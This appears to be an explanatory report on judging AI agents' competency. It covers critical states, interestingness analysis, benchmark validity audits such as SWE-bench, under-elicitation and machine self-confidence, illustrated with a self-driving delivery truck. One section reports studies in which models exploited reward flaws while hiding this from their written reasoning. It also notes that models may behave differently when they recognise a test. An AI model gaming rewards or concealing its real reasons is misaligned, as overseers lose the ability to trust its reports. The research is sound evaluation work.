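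The table is the more competent program on that test by the definition of competency used here, whichever doctor is right about understanding. Beyond the test, Dr Decode has the more useful information, though the two percentages don't show this. If the table lists only whole seconds, it has no entry for 2.5 seconds, while the equation gives 30.6 metres. Someone who knows that the equation leaves out air resistance can also predict that it will fail for a feather.

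This is a serious objection to treating explanation as irrelevant to competency, and for untested contexts I think it succeeds.

 

Even an evaluator who just applies the truck's old success rate to the new town is assuming that whatever made the truck succeed is also present there. Assessing competency is still different from explaining decisions, because an explanation is evidence about competency, and judging that evidence requires a standard. The explanation also has to cover what the truck relies on everywhere, which an explanation of one turn may not do.

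The bakery could instead send each truck on 50 trial runs in the second town and ignore the reasons. This is sensible when a failure means losing a load of doughnuts, but much less attractive when a failure could kill someone or when there are too many possible situations to try.

### Critical states

Some methods use information about an agent's decisions to help people judge its competency. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) observe that most decisions hardly matter. A car on an empty motorway can drift slightly left or right without affecting the journey, but a car in traffic has to slow down at once if the one in front brakes hard. A person may learn more from seeing what the agent does in the few situations that matter than from watching it for an hour.

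To find these situations, they use the value Q(s, a), which is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. A state is critical if the best action is much better than the average one:

maxₐ Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over all actions > t

The designer chooses the threshold t. Suppose the truck's five actions at a quiet junction are worth 300, 295, 290, 285 and 280, so the best is 10 above the average. At a junction near the gang, they are worth 300, −850, −900, −900 and −950, so the best is 960 above the average. With a threshold of 200, only the second junction is critical.

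A second definition, based on the agent's choices instead of its values, counts a state as critical if the agent acts with little randomness there. This works only if the agent acts randomly in other states, so Huang and colleagues trained the agent to act as randomly as it could without losing much reward. In practice, they found the definition based on values more reliable.

The person then compares the agent's critical states with their own. A driver might notice that a self-driving car treats stopping at an empty crossing as vital, which is a false alarm. The driver might also notice that none of the car's critical states shows a pedestrian crossing the road where there are no markings, and so be ready to brake. The car might also recognise a critical state but take the wrong action.

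Huang and colleagues tested how 72 participants reacted to such errors, using the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. Some participants saw a set of critical states with at most one kind of error, and others learnt only that the program won 95 per cent of its games. Seeing a wrong action clearly lowered people's trust, but false alarms and missing states had no significant effect on their ratings. Almost half of the people who had seen only correct behaviour would still have taken over from the program in a critical state like one it had handled well.

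The main experiment had 60 participants and two simulated cars. One car had trained for 10,000 rounds and crashed once every 700 time steps on average. The other had trained for 3,000 rounds and crashed about as often, once every 640 time steps, but it failed in a few simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Participants saw each car in ten critical states, in randomly chosen states, or in a one-minute drive, and then rated how likely they were to take control in various situations.

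Those who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take over from the worse car. In the other two groups, the likelihood of taking over did not differ significantly between the cars. Stated trust differed in the same direction, but not significantly. The experiment was small, and it used a task that most adults understand, whereas a dispatcher who has never planned a route around a gang might not recognise a wrong turn.

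The agent's mistakes also affect which states it identifies as critical. If the truck's software is wrong about the gang because a sensor is silent, it rates all five actions at the dangerous junction as about equally good. The junction then doesn't appear among the critical states, and the dispatcher would have to notice that it was missing. Israelsen and colleagues point out that the method is only as good as the agent's reward and value functions, and that the policy also has to cover all the critical states.

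Huang and colleagues leave open whether to trust an agent that performs very well but has the wrong critical states. They suspect not, because it will probably fail in some situation outside its training. This is the same objection about untested contexts. An evaluator could test their suspicion by looking for such situations before deploying the agent.

### Interestingness analysis

Pedro Sequeira and Melinda Gervasio of the research institute SRI International look for a wider range of revealing moments, which they call "interesting". Their method analyses the record of a reinforcement-learning agent, one that has learnt from rewards by trial and error. In the version that Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IxDRL*, describe, a program scores each moment on up to seven dimensions:

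- Value: how much future reward the agent expects.
- Confidence: how strongly it favours some actions over others.
- Goal conduciveness: how fast the expected reward is rising or falling.
- Incongruity: how far the latest reward and prospects differ from what the agent expected.
- Riskiness: how much depends on choosing the right action.
- Stochasticity: how unpredictable the results of the same action are.
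- Familiarity: how closely several separately trained models of the world agree about what happens next.

To score confidence, for example, the program measures how evenly the agent spreads its probabilities over the available actions, on a scale from 0 to 1, then doubles that number and subtracts the result from 1. A truck scores −1 if it gives each of five actions a probability of 20 per cent, 1 if it is certain of its choice, and about 0.42 if it gives one action 90 per cent and each of the others 2.5 per cent.

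A high confidence score does not mean that an agent is competent. Sequeira and Gervasio analysed 1,000 runs of each of three agents. The agent that controlled a hopping robot performed very well, but its average confidence was only −0.8. The agent that commanded troops in the strategy game StarCraft II had a higher average confidence, about 0, but reached its main objective in only 36 per cent of runs. The first agent's confidence was low because it hardly matters how the robot moves its foot in mid-air, so the agent has no reason to prefer one movement. Its confidence in controlling the foot rose as the robot prepared to jump.

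The scores are more useful for finding conditions in which an agent does well or badly. The third agent played Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Sequeira and Gervasio grouped its runs by their average scores on these dimensions, without using the points it had won. One group of 226 runs averaged 318 points, and another group of 451 runs averaged fewer than 12. A third contained 190 runs late in the game, when few bricks were left and the agent failed to hit them. A designer could respond by giving the agent more practice at hitting the last few bricks. However, Sequeira and Gervasio used five groups for ease of illustration, although their statistical criterion favoured 14, and they did not test whether the groups help anyone judge an agent.

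Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) had tested people's judgements with an earlier version in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They trained three agents to play Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and then a river. One played well. Another could see cars from so far away that it was overcautious. The third received such a large penalty for falling into the river that it never tried to cross it. The researchers recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77, who watched short clips and judged where each agent spent its time and where it needed practice.

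The choice of clips had a large effect. The researchers scored the gap between people's answers about time and the truth from 0, a perfect match, to 1. Clips of the situations the agent valued most gave a gap of 0.09 for the good player and 0.60 for the one that feared water. Clips of the situations it valued least gave gaps of 0.45 and 0.03, respectively. A company that shows customers only its agent's best moments may therefore mislead them, even though every clip is genuine.

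None of the 11 kinds of summary gave an accurate picture of where the fearful agent needed practice, with gaps from 0.44 to 0.80. The scoring may partly explain this. Sequeira and Gervasio treated the places where an agent died as the places where it needed practice, but this agent never died in the river because it never entered it. Anyone who correctly saw that it needed to learn to cross the river would therefore have increased the gap.

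### Proofs about a model

Another way to assess competency is formal verification. Engineers write a requirement, such as "the truck never enters a junction where the gang is", in a logical language, and a program checks whether every possible run of a mathematical model satisfies it. If every run does, they have a proof that covers even runs no one has tried. Otherwise, some tools can produce a run that breaks the requirement and explain what went wrong.

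Israelsen and Ahmed call such structured evidence that a system meets its design specifications a "hard" assurance. They contrast it with "soft" assurances, which aim to influence a user's trust. A proof may satisfy a regulator without affecting how much the dispatcher trusts the system.

Chance makes proof harder. The truck has to estimate the gang's position, so the engineers cannot prove that it will avoid capture. They would have to prove something weaker, such as a limit on the probability of capture. If the risk at each junction is at most 2 per cent according to the model, the risk over ten junctions is at most 20 per cent. The true figure may be far lower, so such a loose limit could make a good truck look unfit for the run. Israelsen and colleagues add that the calculations become impractical for complex problems, and that it is difficult to translate ordinary requirements into precise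 logic.

The proof also applies only to the model, which may not match the real roads. Suppose the model assumes that a silent sensor means an empty junction. The engineers could correctly prove that the truck always avoids the gang in the model, but if heavy rain silenced a sensor, the real truck could still drive into an ambush. To rely on the proof, the dispatcher needs separate evidence that the sensors behave as the model assumes, which could come from testing them in the rain.

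### Do explanations help people spot mistakes?

People who work with an AI adviser have to decide whether to accept each of its answers. An explanation helps if it makes them accept more of the right answers, reject more of the wrong ones, or both. Experimenters therefore need to count right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected separately.

Suppose an adviser gets 80 of 100 questions right. Without explanations, people accept 56 of its right answers and 8 of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 64 and 12. They trust the adviser more but have become worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, because their acceptance of right answers has risen only from 70 to 80 per cent, while their acceptance of wrong answers has risen from 40 to 60 per cent.

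In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues asked participants to judge whether reviews of beers and books were favourable, and to answer reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right.

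Later evidence supports the same conclusion on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to how the combination performed relative to the better of the two alone. Explanations could still help on some tasks, because this result is an average over many.

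One plausible reason for the weak results is that people judge explanations by whether they sound sensible, and explanations of wrong answers often do. An explanation should help more when checking it is easier than doing the task. The dispatcher can't check the reason for a detour if the truck's log gives only "gang near the quarry", but can if the log includes a time-stamped camera image of the motorcycles.

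The choice of what to measure also matters. Israelsen and Ahmed describe work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to increase the trust people reported, but their behaviour did not change to match. Israelsen and Ahmed therefore recommend trying to influence what people do with a system, such as which tasks they give it, instead of how much they say they trust it. In some experiments, reports of an agent's competency have improved people's decisions about how to use it, though these reports forecast the agent's success without explaining its individual decisions.

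### Does stated reasoning reflect the real cause?

Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it reflects the process that produced the decision, as the explanations so far have done. The truck's planner calculates the expected reward of each road and takes the road with the highest one, so its log records the actual cause of each turn. Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but the text may leave out what determined the answer.

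Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions the hints that influence their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added, the hint had probably caused the change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

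In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks with a flaw that let them earn rewards for wrong answers. The models learnt to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it in less than 2 per cent of cases. Both models are several generations old, so these figures may not apply to current systems. The experiments also used hints that a model could follow without working anything out. Written reasoning may be more faithful when a problem can't be solved without intermediate steps, because the answer then depends on them.

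A model with a high success rate on a company's tasks is competent at them even if its stated reasoning is unfaithful, but unfaithful reasoning can mislead people about how the model will perform in new contexts. Suppose a model recommends loans accurately in one city and always cites the applicant's income, but actually relies on the postcode, which correlates with income there. A bank that trusted the stated reason would wrongly expect the model to work equally well in a city where rich and poor people share postcodes.

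If a model's written reasoning describes a plan to cheat, evaluators have good grounds to investigate. But the model may have cheated without mentioning a plan, so they also need to examine its actions and its code.

Evaluators can test a model's stated reason for a decision by changing the factor it cites. For example, if a bank's model gives income as the reason for a recommendation, the bank could change the income on the application and keep the postcode the same, then do the reverse. If only changing the postcode changes the recommendation, the explanation was false, however reasonable it sounded. Income might matter only in borderline cases, so the bank should test many applicants, including some near the borderline.

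## Actual competency and what tests measure

A bank that tests its loan model on a few hundred applicants wants to know how the model will treat everyone else who applies. Similarly, the bakery has to make decisions about its trucks' future runs with records only of past ones.

### Actual, measured and perceived competency

Suppose a truck would deliver 85 per cent of its loads on time if the bakery could send it out on every kind of night it might face. In 20 trial runs, it succeeds 18 times. The dispatcher mainly remembers the two failures and thinks it succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. The truck's actual competency is 85 per cent, its measured competency is 90 per cent, and its perceived competency, to the dispatcher, is about 60 per cent.

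Nobody can observe the 85 per cent directly, because most of the runs it describes never take place. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, give a formula for this kind of quantity:

E(M) = average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

f(t) is the performance of model M on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q describes how often each task comes up. For the truck, Q would cover every combination of route, weather and gang. A benchmark averages results on a fixed set of tasks, and this average estimates E(M) well only if the set represents Q. Anyone who states an agent's actual competency therefore has to specify Q, because the same truck would have a lower competency in a rainier town.

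### Eighteen successes in twenty runs

With only 20 runs, chance has a large effect on the measured success rate. For 18 successes, the 95 per cent confidence interval (Wilson) is about 70 to 97 per cent. The dispatcher needs a rate above 75 per cent to make a run worthwhile, so the trial does not establish whether the truck is reliable enough. A truck that succeeds exactly 75 per cent of the time would have 18 or more successes in about one such trial in eleven.

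More runs narrow the interval:

| Successes | Runs | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 20 | 90% | 70–97% |
| 180 | 200 | 90% | 85–93% |
| 1,800 | 2,000 | 90% | 89–91% |

The calculation assumes that each run is drawn independently from the conditions the dispatcher cares about. Twenty runs down the same road on the same evening are much weaker evidence than twenty on different roads and evenings, because one badly placed sensor could affect them all.

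The interval also applies only to the conditions in the sample. Suppose the truck's true success rate is 97.5 per cent on dry days and 70 per cent on wet ones, and an engineer makes 2,000 runs in a dry summer. The interval will probably be about 97 to 98 per cent. If half the days in winter are wet, the truck will then succeed on about 84 per cent of its runs, far below the interval. Another 2,000 dry runs would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 84 per cent.

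### Is there anything behind the estimates?

Even if nobody ever observes actual competency, estimates of it can be compared by how well they predict results. Suppose the truck makes another 100 runs and succeeds on 86. Someone who gave each run a 90 per cent chance of success has a Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and result) of 0.122. The dispatcher, who gave each run 60 per cent, has a worse score of 0.188. If the two estimates were equally arbitrary opinions, as a sceptic could argue, we would have no reason to expect one based on trials to keep predicting better.

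Trials help to predict later runs because something about the truck and its surroundings stays the same, and a claim about actual competency is a claim about how the truck would perform given whatever stays the same. A sceptic who accepts only that the estimate is useful has therefore accepted nearly all that is meant by a claim about actual competency.

Researchers can rank estimates of language models' abilities in the same way. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), a master's thesis at Oxford, compared ways of inferring a few underlying capabilities from many benchmark scores. Social scientists had used statistics from human intelligence testing, while computer scientists had adapted scaling laws, which predict performance from a model's size. Size predicts performance so strongly that the "capabilities" both methods produced tended to mostly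 reflect size.

In Kearns's own method, size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores, with an allowance for errors in the scores. It predicted results on benchmarks left out of the calculation more accurately than the method based on scaling laws, which is evidence that its estimates capture something beyond the scores used to produce them. However, it was only tested on other benchmarks, and predicting those accurately doesn't guarantee that it can predict how well a model does paid work.

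Kearns also hopes that many flawed benchmarks together will give a good estimate because their errors will average out. This works if the errors are independent. But if every mathematics benchmark has leaked into the training data, averaging ten of them gives a stable figure that is too high.

### Whether a test measures the skill it is named after

A trial delivery is a sample of the work itself, but with an "evasion test" in a simulator, the bakery has to infer the truck's skill at evasion from its score. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score supports such an inference. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that the question of construct validity arises whenever someone interprets a test as a measure of a quality that is not "operationally defined", such as intelligence or, here, evasion.

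Several kinds of evidence help show whether a test measures a truck's ability to evade pursuers. The test should include every important kind of chase (content validity). Trucks that do well on it should also do well on other tests of evasion (convergent validity), and the scores should not simply reflect some other ability, such as route planning (discriminant validity). Trucks with high scores should lose fewer loads on real roads (predictive validity). *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that consistent scores are not enough, because a test can give the same result every time while leaving out much of what it should cover. An evasion test with no night-time chases would have this gap.

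The largest recent review of AI benchmarks on this point is by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*. They started from 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and narrowed them to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then answered a set of questions about each. Among the findings:

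- 78 per cent of the articles defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were of disputed concepts, such as "harmlessness".
- 27 per cent chose at least some of their test items because they were readily available.
- Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks.
- 16 per cent used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- 53 per cent offered any evidence of construct validity.

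Convenient questions can distort a test in ways that are easy to miss. Students take AIME, an American mathematics contest, without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A benchmark that reuses AIME questions is therefore a poor measure of how a model handles awkward numbers.

A single expert usually judged each article in the review, and agreement was only moderate on the 46 that two experts judged. The conference proceedings it drew on also miss many benchmarks that companies publish themselves. The review's main limit is that Bean and colleagues counted how many articles gave evidence of validity, but did not test whether the benchmarks are valid. *The Benchmark Trap* cites the review to support its claim that many benchmarks are "largely useless". That goes too far, since a test without a written justification may still be a good one.

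*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) uses many models' scores on 56 benchmarks to examine convergent and discriminant validity, and reports that this method can expose substantial problems in individual benchmarks. Discriminant validity is hard to establish for language models because stronger models do better at almost everything, so a mathematics benchmark may correlate with a reading benchmark even if they test different skills. The paper suggests that later work could first remove the main component that all the scores share.

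Tests made for people need special care when used on models. A person who passes a medical licensing exam has usually also learnt to talk to patients, but a model that passes may not have. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which reviews 52 studies of good evaluation practice, warns that a concept validated for humans may not apply to AI, and that a concept validated for one class of AI system may not apply to another.

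An overall score may also combine very uneven abilities. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, in which a model scored 54 per cent overall but between 27 and 74 per cent on individual topics.

They also looked for gaps in the benchmarks themselves. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into tens of thousands of concepts, and recorded which concepts became active as the model read ten popular benchmarks. English football was among the most heavily covered concepts, while 314 concepts, including some legal ones, were missing altogether. Many of the concepts are irrelevant to a given benchmark's purpose, so a gap is only a reason to look more closely.

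### One benchmark, errors in both directions

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions for tests in which an agent carries out a task. Task validity requires that an agent succeed at the task if and only if it has the target capability, so shortcuts and impossible tasks violate it. Outcome validity requires that the agent get a pass if and only if it succeeds, so bad grading violates it.

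SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of AI programming, has had both kinds of problem. It contains 500 bug fixes from 12 public Python projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a change. To pass, the change must satisfy automated tests hidden from the model, some checking that the bug is gone and others that everything else still works. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, after three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove unfair ones.

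OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One set of tests, for example, required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name failed. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for additional features. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

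The 59.4 per cent applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because a model struggled with them. It represents 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. If all 82 were impossible to pass, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so there was little room to measure further progress.

The models' training data also contained some of the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini gave details of one fix, including line numbers, when given little more than the problem's identification code. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests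 required a parameter missing from the description, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software.

This shows that contamination happened, but not how many points it added to each model's score. GPT-5 had access to the correct fixes while it asked its questions, so it could have revealed some of them. OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks.

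Errors that raise a test score do not reliably cancel errors that lower it. Suppose agent A can fix 70 of 100 bugs and agent B can fix 75. Faulty tests reject 10 correct fixes from each. A saw more of the answers in training, so it passes on 10 bugs it could not otherwise have fixed, while B passes on 2. A scores 70 and B scores 67, so the weaker agent ranks first. A's score matches its actual ability, but only by coincidence, and this cannot be determined from the score alone.

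An audit of failures mainly finds cases where an agent was wrongly marked as failing. OpenAI did not examine the problems that o3 solved every time, and some of these may have tests that are too lenient. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which sorts 150 recorded failures into agent errors, grading errors, broken tasks and unclear cases, acknowledges the same limitation. Its sample contains no recorded successes, so it cannot estimate how many successes were undeserved.

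To decide whether the agent or the task is at fault for a failure, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) compares the instructions with what the tests require. The agent is at fault if it ignored a clear requirement, but the task is at fault if the agent would have had to guess the requirement, even if its solution was wrong for other reasons too.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, investigators working with AI agents judged 27.4 per cent of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and a separate group of engineers put the share at 34.1 per cent.

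A model that passes 80.3 per cent of the tasks must have passed some of the broken ones, so not all the broken tasks are impossible. Some have tests that check too little, which lets incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, but the agent-assisted review did so in only 4.1 per cent.

Grading errors also affect tests of tasks other than bug fixing. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that faulty checks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, led to performance on its web-browser tasks being underestimated by 28 per cent. It also reports that adding tests to SWE-bench Verified changed 41 per cent of the leaderboard.

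### Would the maintainers accept the code?

A benchmark can grade every answer as intended and still be easier than the job. Epoch AI observes that SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of simple bugs in a few well-known projects. Code that passes the tests may also be unacceptable to a project's maintainers.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a study in which four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without being told which changes came from AI. They accepted or rejected each one as they would in their normal work, except that they did not require tests. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted.

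The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human fixes. METR used this as the baseline, so a model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted would have an adjusted score of 50 per cent. On this scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. They objected to some for poor style, but others broke code elsewhere in the software or did not fix the bug.

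Without the baseline, the gap would have been 35 points, because the comparison would have assumed that people's work is always accepted. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls the error of judging a machine against an inflated idea of human competence "anthropofabulation". It leads people to deny machines abilities they have, whereas the opposite error, reading human abilities into machines, leads people to overestimate them.

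METR does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors normally revise their code after a review, and better instructions might have solved many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be larger or smaller for current models. The study does show that code can pass the tests without satisfying the maintainers, so a company that wants code its own engineers will accept needs evidence of how maintainers judge it.

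METR also had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the automated tests, covering 27 bugs, and found only one bug for which the tests had rejected a valid change. This rate is much lower than OpenAI's 59.4 per cent, but OpenAI had selected the problems most likely to have faulty tests. It also looked for tests that could reject a correct fix, whereas METR counted cases in which the tests had rejected a change that a maintainer would accept.

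### Getting less out of a model than it can do

Even with correct grading, a score may be too low because the evaluator used a poor prompt, left out a tool or stopped the agent too early. Researchers call this *under-elicitation*. In an extreme example, Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) recorded how one language model's internal activity changed when it reasoned step by step, then added a translated version of that change to a smaller model's activity as the smaller model answered questions. The smaller model's accuracy on MATH rose from 8.0 to 20.1 per cent without further training.

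They call a capability "latent" if prompting or an intervention of this kind can bring it out, and "absent" if the model would need training to acquire it. The 8 per cent score understated what the smaller model could be made to do, but it was accurate for anyone who used the model as it came, such as a customer who cannot alter its internal activity. The 20 per cent score is more relevant to a regulator who wants to know what a determined user could get out of a model whose parameters are public.

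Budgets raise the same issue. Suppose an agent finishes 40 per cent of a company's tasks in an hour and 60 per cent in four hours. If the company can wait overnight, a one-hour test will understate the agent's competency for the company's purposes. If a customer is waiting on the telephone, even the 40 per cent figure is too high. Evaluators should therefore report what Carro and colleagues call the operational context, which includes the budget, the settings, and whether they tested the raw model or a finished assistant.

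Refusals lower a score if the evaluator counts them as failures. A hospital whose assistant refuses to discuss drug doses should count them, since the work doesn't get done. But an official who wants to know whether the model could help a poisoner should not, because someone may find a prompt that gets round the refusal. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which can make a score too high or too low.

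A company can avoid several of these problems by testing an agent on its own work. It might take 50 bugs from its private code, all fixed after the model's training ended, and give the agent its usual tools and time limits. Its own engineers would then review the results. If they accept 30 of the 50 fixes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the agent's success rate is about 46 to 72 per cent. That is much less precise than a score from thousands of public problems, but it comes from the code the agent will work on.

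## The agent's estimate of its own competency

A company that tests an agent on 50 bugs from its own code learns how often the agent succeeds on average, but not whether it will fix the next bug. The agent has the details of that bug, so in principle it could estimate its chance of fixing it. Similarly, accurate reports from a self-driving truck that it had a 40 per cent chance of success tonight and a 95 per cent chance tomorrow would be more useful to a dispatcher than an overall success rate of 85 per cent.

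DARPA (2019), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme on this problem called Competency-Aware Machine Learning. The agency said that autonomous systems could not give real-time feedback when weather or lighting made their competency fluctuate. According to the programme's web page, *CAML*, learning systems also could not report how complete their training was for a given task or how likely they were to succeed under specific conditions.

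### Five factors

Israelsen and colleagues call an agent's assessment of its own abilities "machine self-confidence", meaning a set of calculated scores. Hutchins and colleagues, who coined the term, relied on experts to enter the scores by hand. The newer framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, calculates them from the agent's own planning. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) explains that experts therefore don't have to assign a value in advance for every scenario the agent might meet. The framework has five factors, each covering a different part of the decision process.

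| Factor | What it assesses | A reason for a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Whether the agent's description of the task matches what the user wants | The dispatcher wants undamaged doughnuts, but the rewards cover only time and capture |
| Model and data validity | Whether the agent's model is close enough to reality | The gang moves faster than the model allows |
| Solver quality | Whether the planner's approximations are good enough for this task | The planner searches three moves ahead on a network that needs twenty |
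| Expected outcomes | Whether the likely results meet the standard | Every road to the customer passes the gang |
| Past experience | What earlier runs, including other agents' runs, suggest about this one | Other trucks keep losing their loads at the same bridge |

Israelsen and colleagues have implemented measures of only two factors, solver quality and expected outcomes. They measure expected outcomes with the partial-moment score described earlier. The other factors are harder to calculate because they depend more on what users want and how designers chose to represent it.

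Alignment can fail in two ways. If the truck's software has no variable for damage to the doughnuts, no choice of rewards will make it protect them. If the variable exists but the penalty for damage is too small, the truck will still take the road with the potholes. Existing methods for inferring people's preferences could help detect a badly chosen penalty, but Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that can show whether a model represents everything the user cares about.

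Model validity is easier to check once the truck has records, which it does not have on its first run in a new town. Suppose the model gives the gang a 2 per cent chance of making an unusually long move at each step, and the records show three such moves in 20 steps. If the model were right, fewer than 1 per cent of 20-step records would contain three or more, so the model is probably wrong.

Past experience can include facts that the model does not represent. In one of Israelsen and colleagues' examples, high fuel prices lead the gang to stop chasing vehicles and wait in ambush instead. The truck's designers may not have foreseen this, but another delivery company's trucks may already have encountered it.

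Improving one factor can make another worse. A more detailed model of the roads should be more valid, but the planner then has more possibilities to search. If the truck's computer is no faster, solver quality may fall.

### When an earlier factor fails

The expected-outcome score is calculated from the plan as given. The unfinished plan in the earlier simulations got the lowest possible score, which correctly forecast the outcome but did not show whether the problem was the roads or the planner. The solver-quality score would have indicated that the planner was at fault. The outcome score depends on solver quality, but not the reverse.

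Solver quality in turn assumes that the model is correct. If the model puts the gang on the wrong road, even an excellent planner will plan for the wrong situation. An agent with a valid model and a good planner can also serve the wrong purpose, if the dispatcher wanted intact doughnuts and the rewards depend only on speed.

The dispatcher might still prefer a single number. Israelsen and colleagues suggest reporting all the scores side by side or using the worst one. The two implemented scores have different ranges (−1 to 1 for expected outcomes, 0 to 2 for solver quality), so an engineer would have to convert them to a common scale before picking the worst. Averaging would be risky because four high scores could offset a low one, even when the problem behind the low score makes the run hopeless.

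### Comparing a fast planner with a slower one

Israelsen and colleagues judge a planner by comparing it with a "trusted" planner, which may use more time, memory or computing power than the truck can spare. The optimal plan would be the ideal standard, but an agent that had it would not need an approximation. The trusted planner's plans need to be good but not perfect. The engineer simulates many runs with each planner and compares the two distributions of total reward.

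A solver-quality score of 1 means that the planners do equally well. The score approaches 0 if the truck's planner does much worse than the trusted one, and 2 if it does much better. It depends on how much the two distributions overlap and on how far apart their averages are, relative to the range of rewards in the training tasks. This range matters because a planner that always earns 1 point and another that always earns 2 don't overlap at all, yet the difference is trivial if rewards elsewhere run from −1,000 to 1,000. (The printed formulas do not fit this description, since they would give a better planner a score below 1, but the published results do fit it.)

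The choice of range can therefore change the assessment. In one artificial example, the truck's planner scores 0.67 when the range is 5 and 0.002 when it is 0.05, although the two distributions do not change.

Running the slow, trusted planner before every trip would cancel the time saved by using a fast one. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) draws on models that use a problem's features to predict how long an algorithm will take to solve it. Engineers run the trusted planner on sample tasks in advance and train a program to predict its rewards from features such as the number of junctions. Before a trip, the truck simulates only its own planner and compares the result with the rewards predicted for the trusted planner.

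Israelsen and colleagues tested the score on tree-search planners that looked different numbers of moves ahead. In the first two experiments they ran the reference planner itself, so no prediction was involved. The simulated truck reached the junction it was aiming for 70 per cent of the time and otherwise ended up at another neighbouring one.

On a network of 13 junctions, the reference planner searched to depth 9. Planners with depths of 6 to 10 did about as well, while those with depths of 1 to 3 did much worse. On a network of 45 junctions, the reference planner searched to depth 25, and the researchers tested every third depth from 1 to 28. Only depths 22 and 28 matched the reference. Depths 7 and 10 did badly, so a planner that is good enough for a small network may be inadequate for a larger one.

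The planner with a depth of 1 scored 0.83 on the larger network and beat every tested depth from 4 to 19. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the intermediate planners searched far enough ahead to make the truck hesitate, at a penalty of 200 points a step, but not far enough to plan a good escape. Testing only depths 1 and 4 could have given the false impression that more search makes the truck worse. The experiment used only one large network, so it doesn't show how common this effect is.

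A truck can score 1 without being competent. If the gang usually catches the truck under the reference planner, a planner that matches the reference will lose about as many loads.

In another experiment, two neural networks trained on 341 random road networks predicted the results of a depth-8 reference. When the truck went where it was steered only 25 per cent of the time, a depth-3 planner scored slightly better than the reference and a depth-1 planner moderately worse. At 75 per cent, the depth-3 planner was slightly worse and the depth-1 planner much worse. It makes sense that planning ahead helps more when the truck usually goes where it is steered. The depth-3 planner's small advantage at 25 per cent may only reflect an error in the networks' prediction.

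### Before, during and after a run

The dispatcher needs an estimate before the truck departs, when cancelling is still cheap. The truck computes the estimate by running 1,000 simulations of up to 50 steps each, or up to 50,000 steps in total. If the results vary widely, it needs more runs to get a stable estimate.

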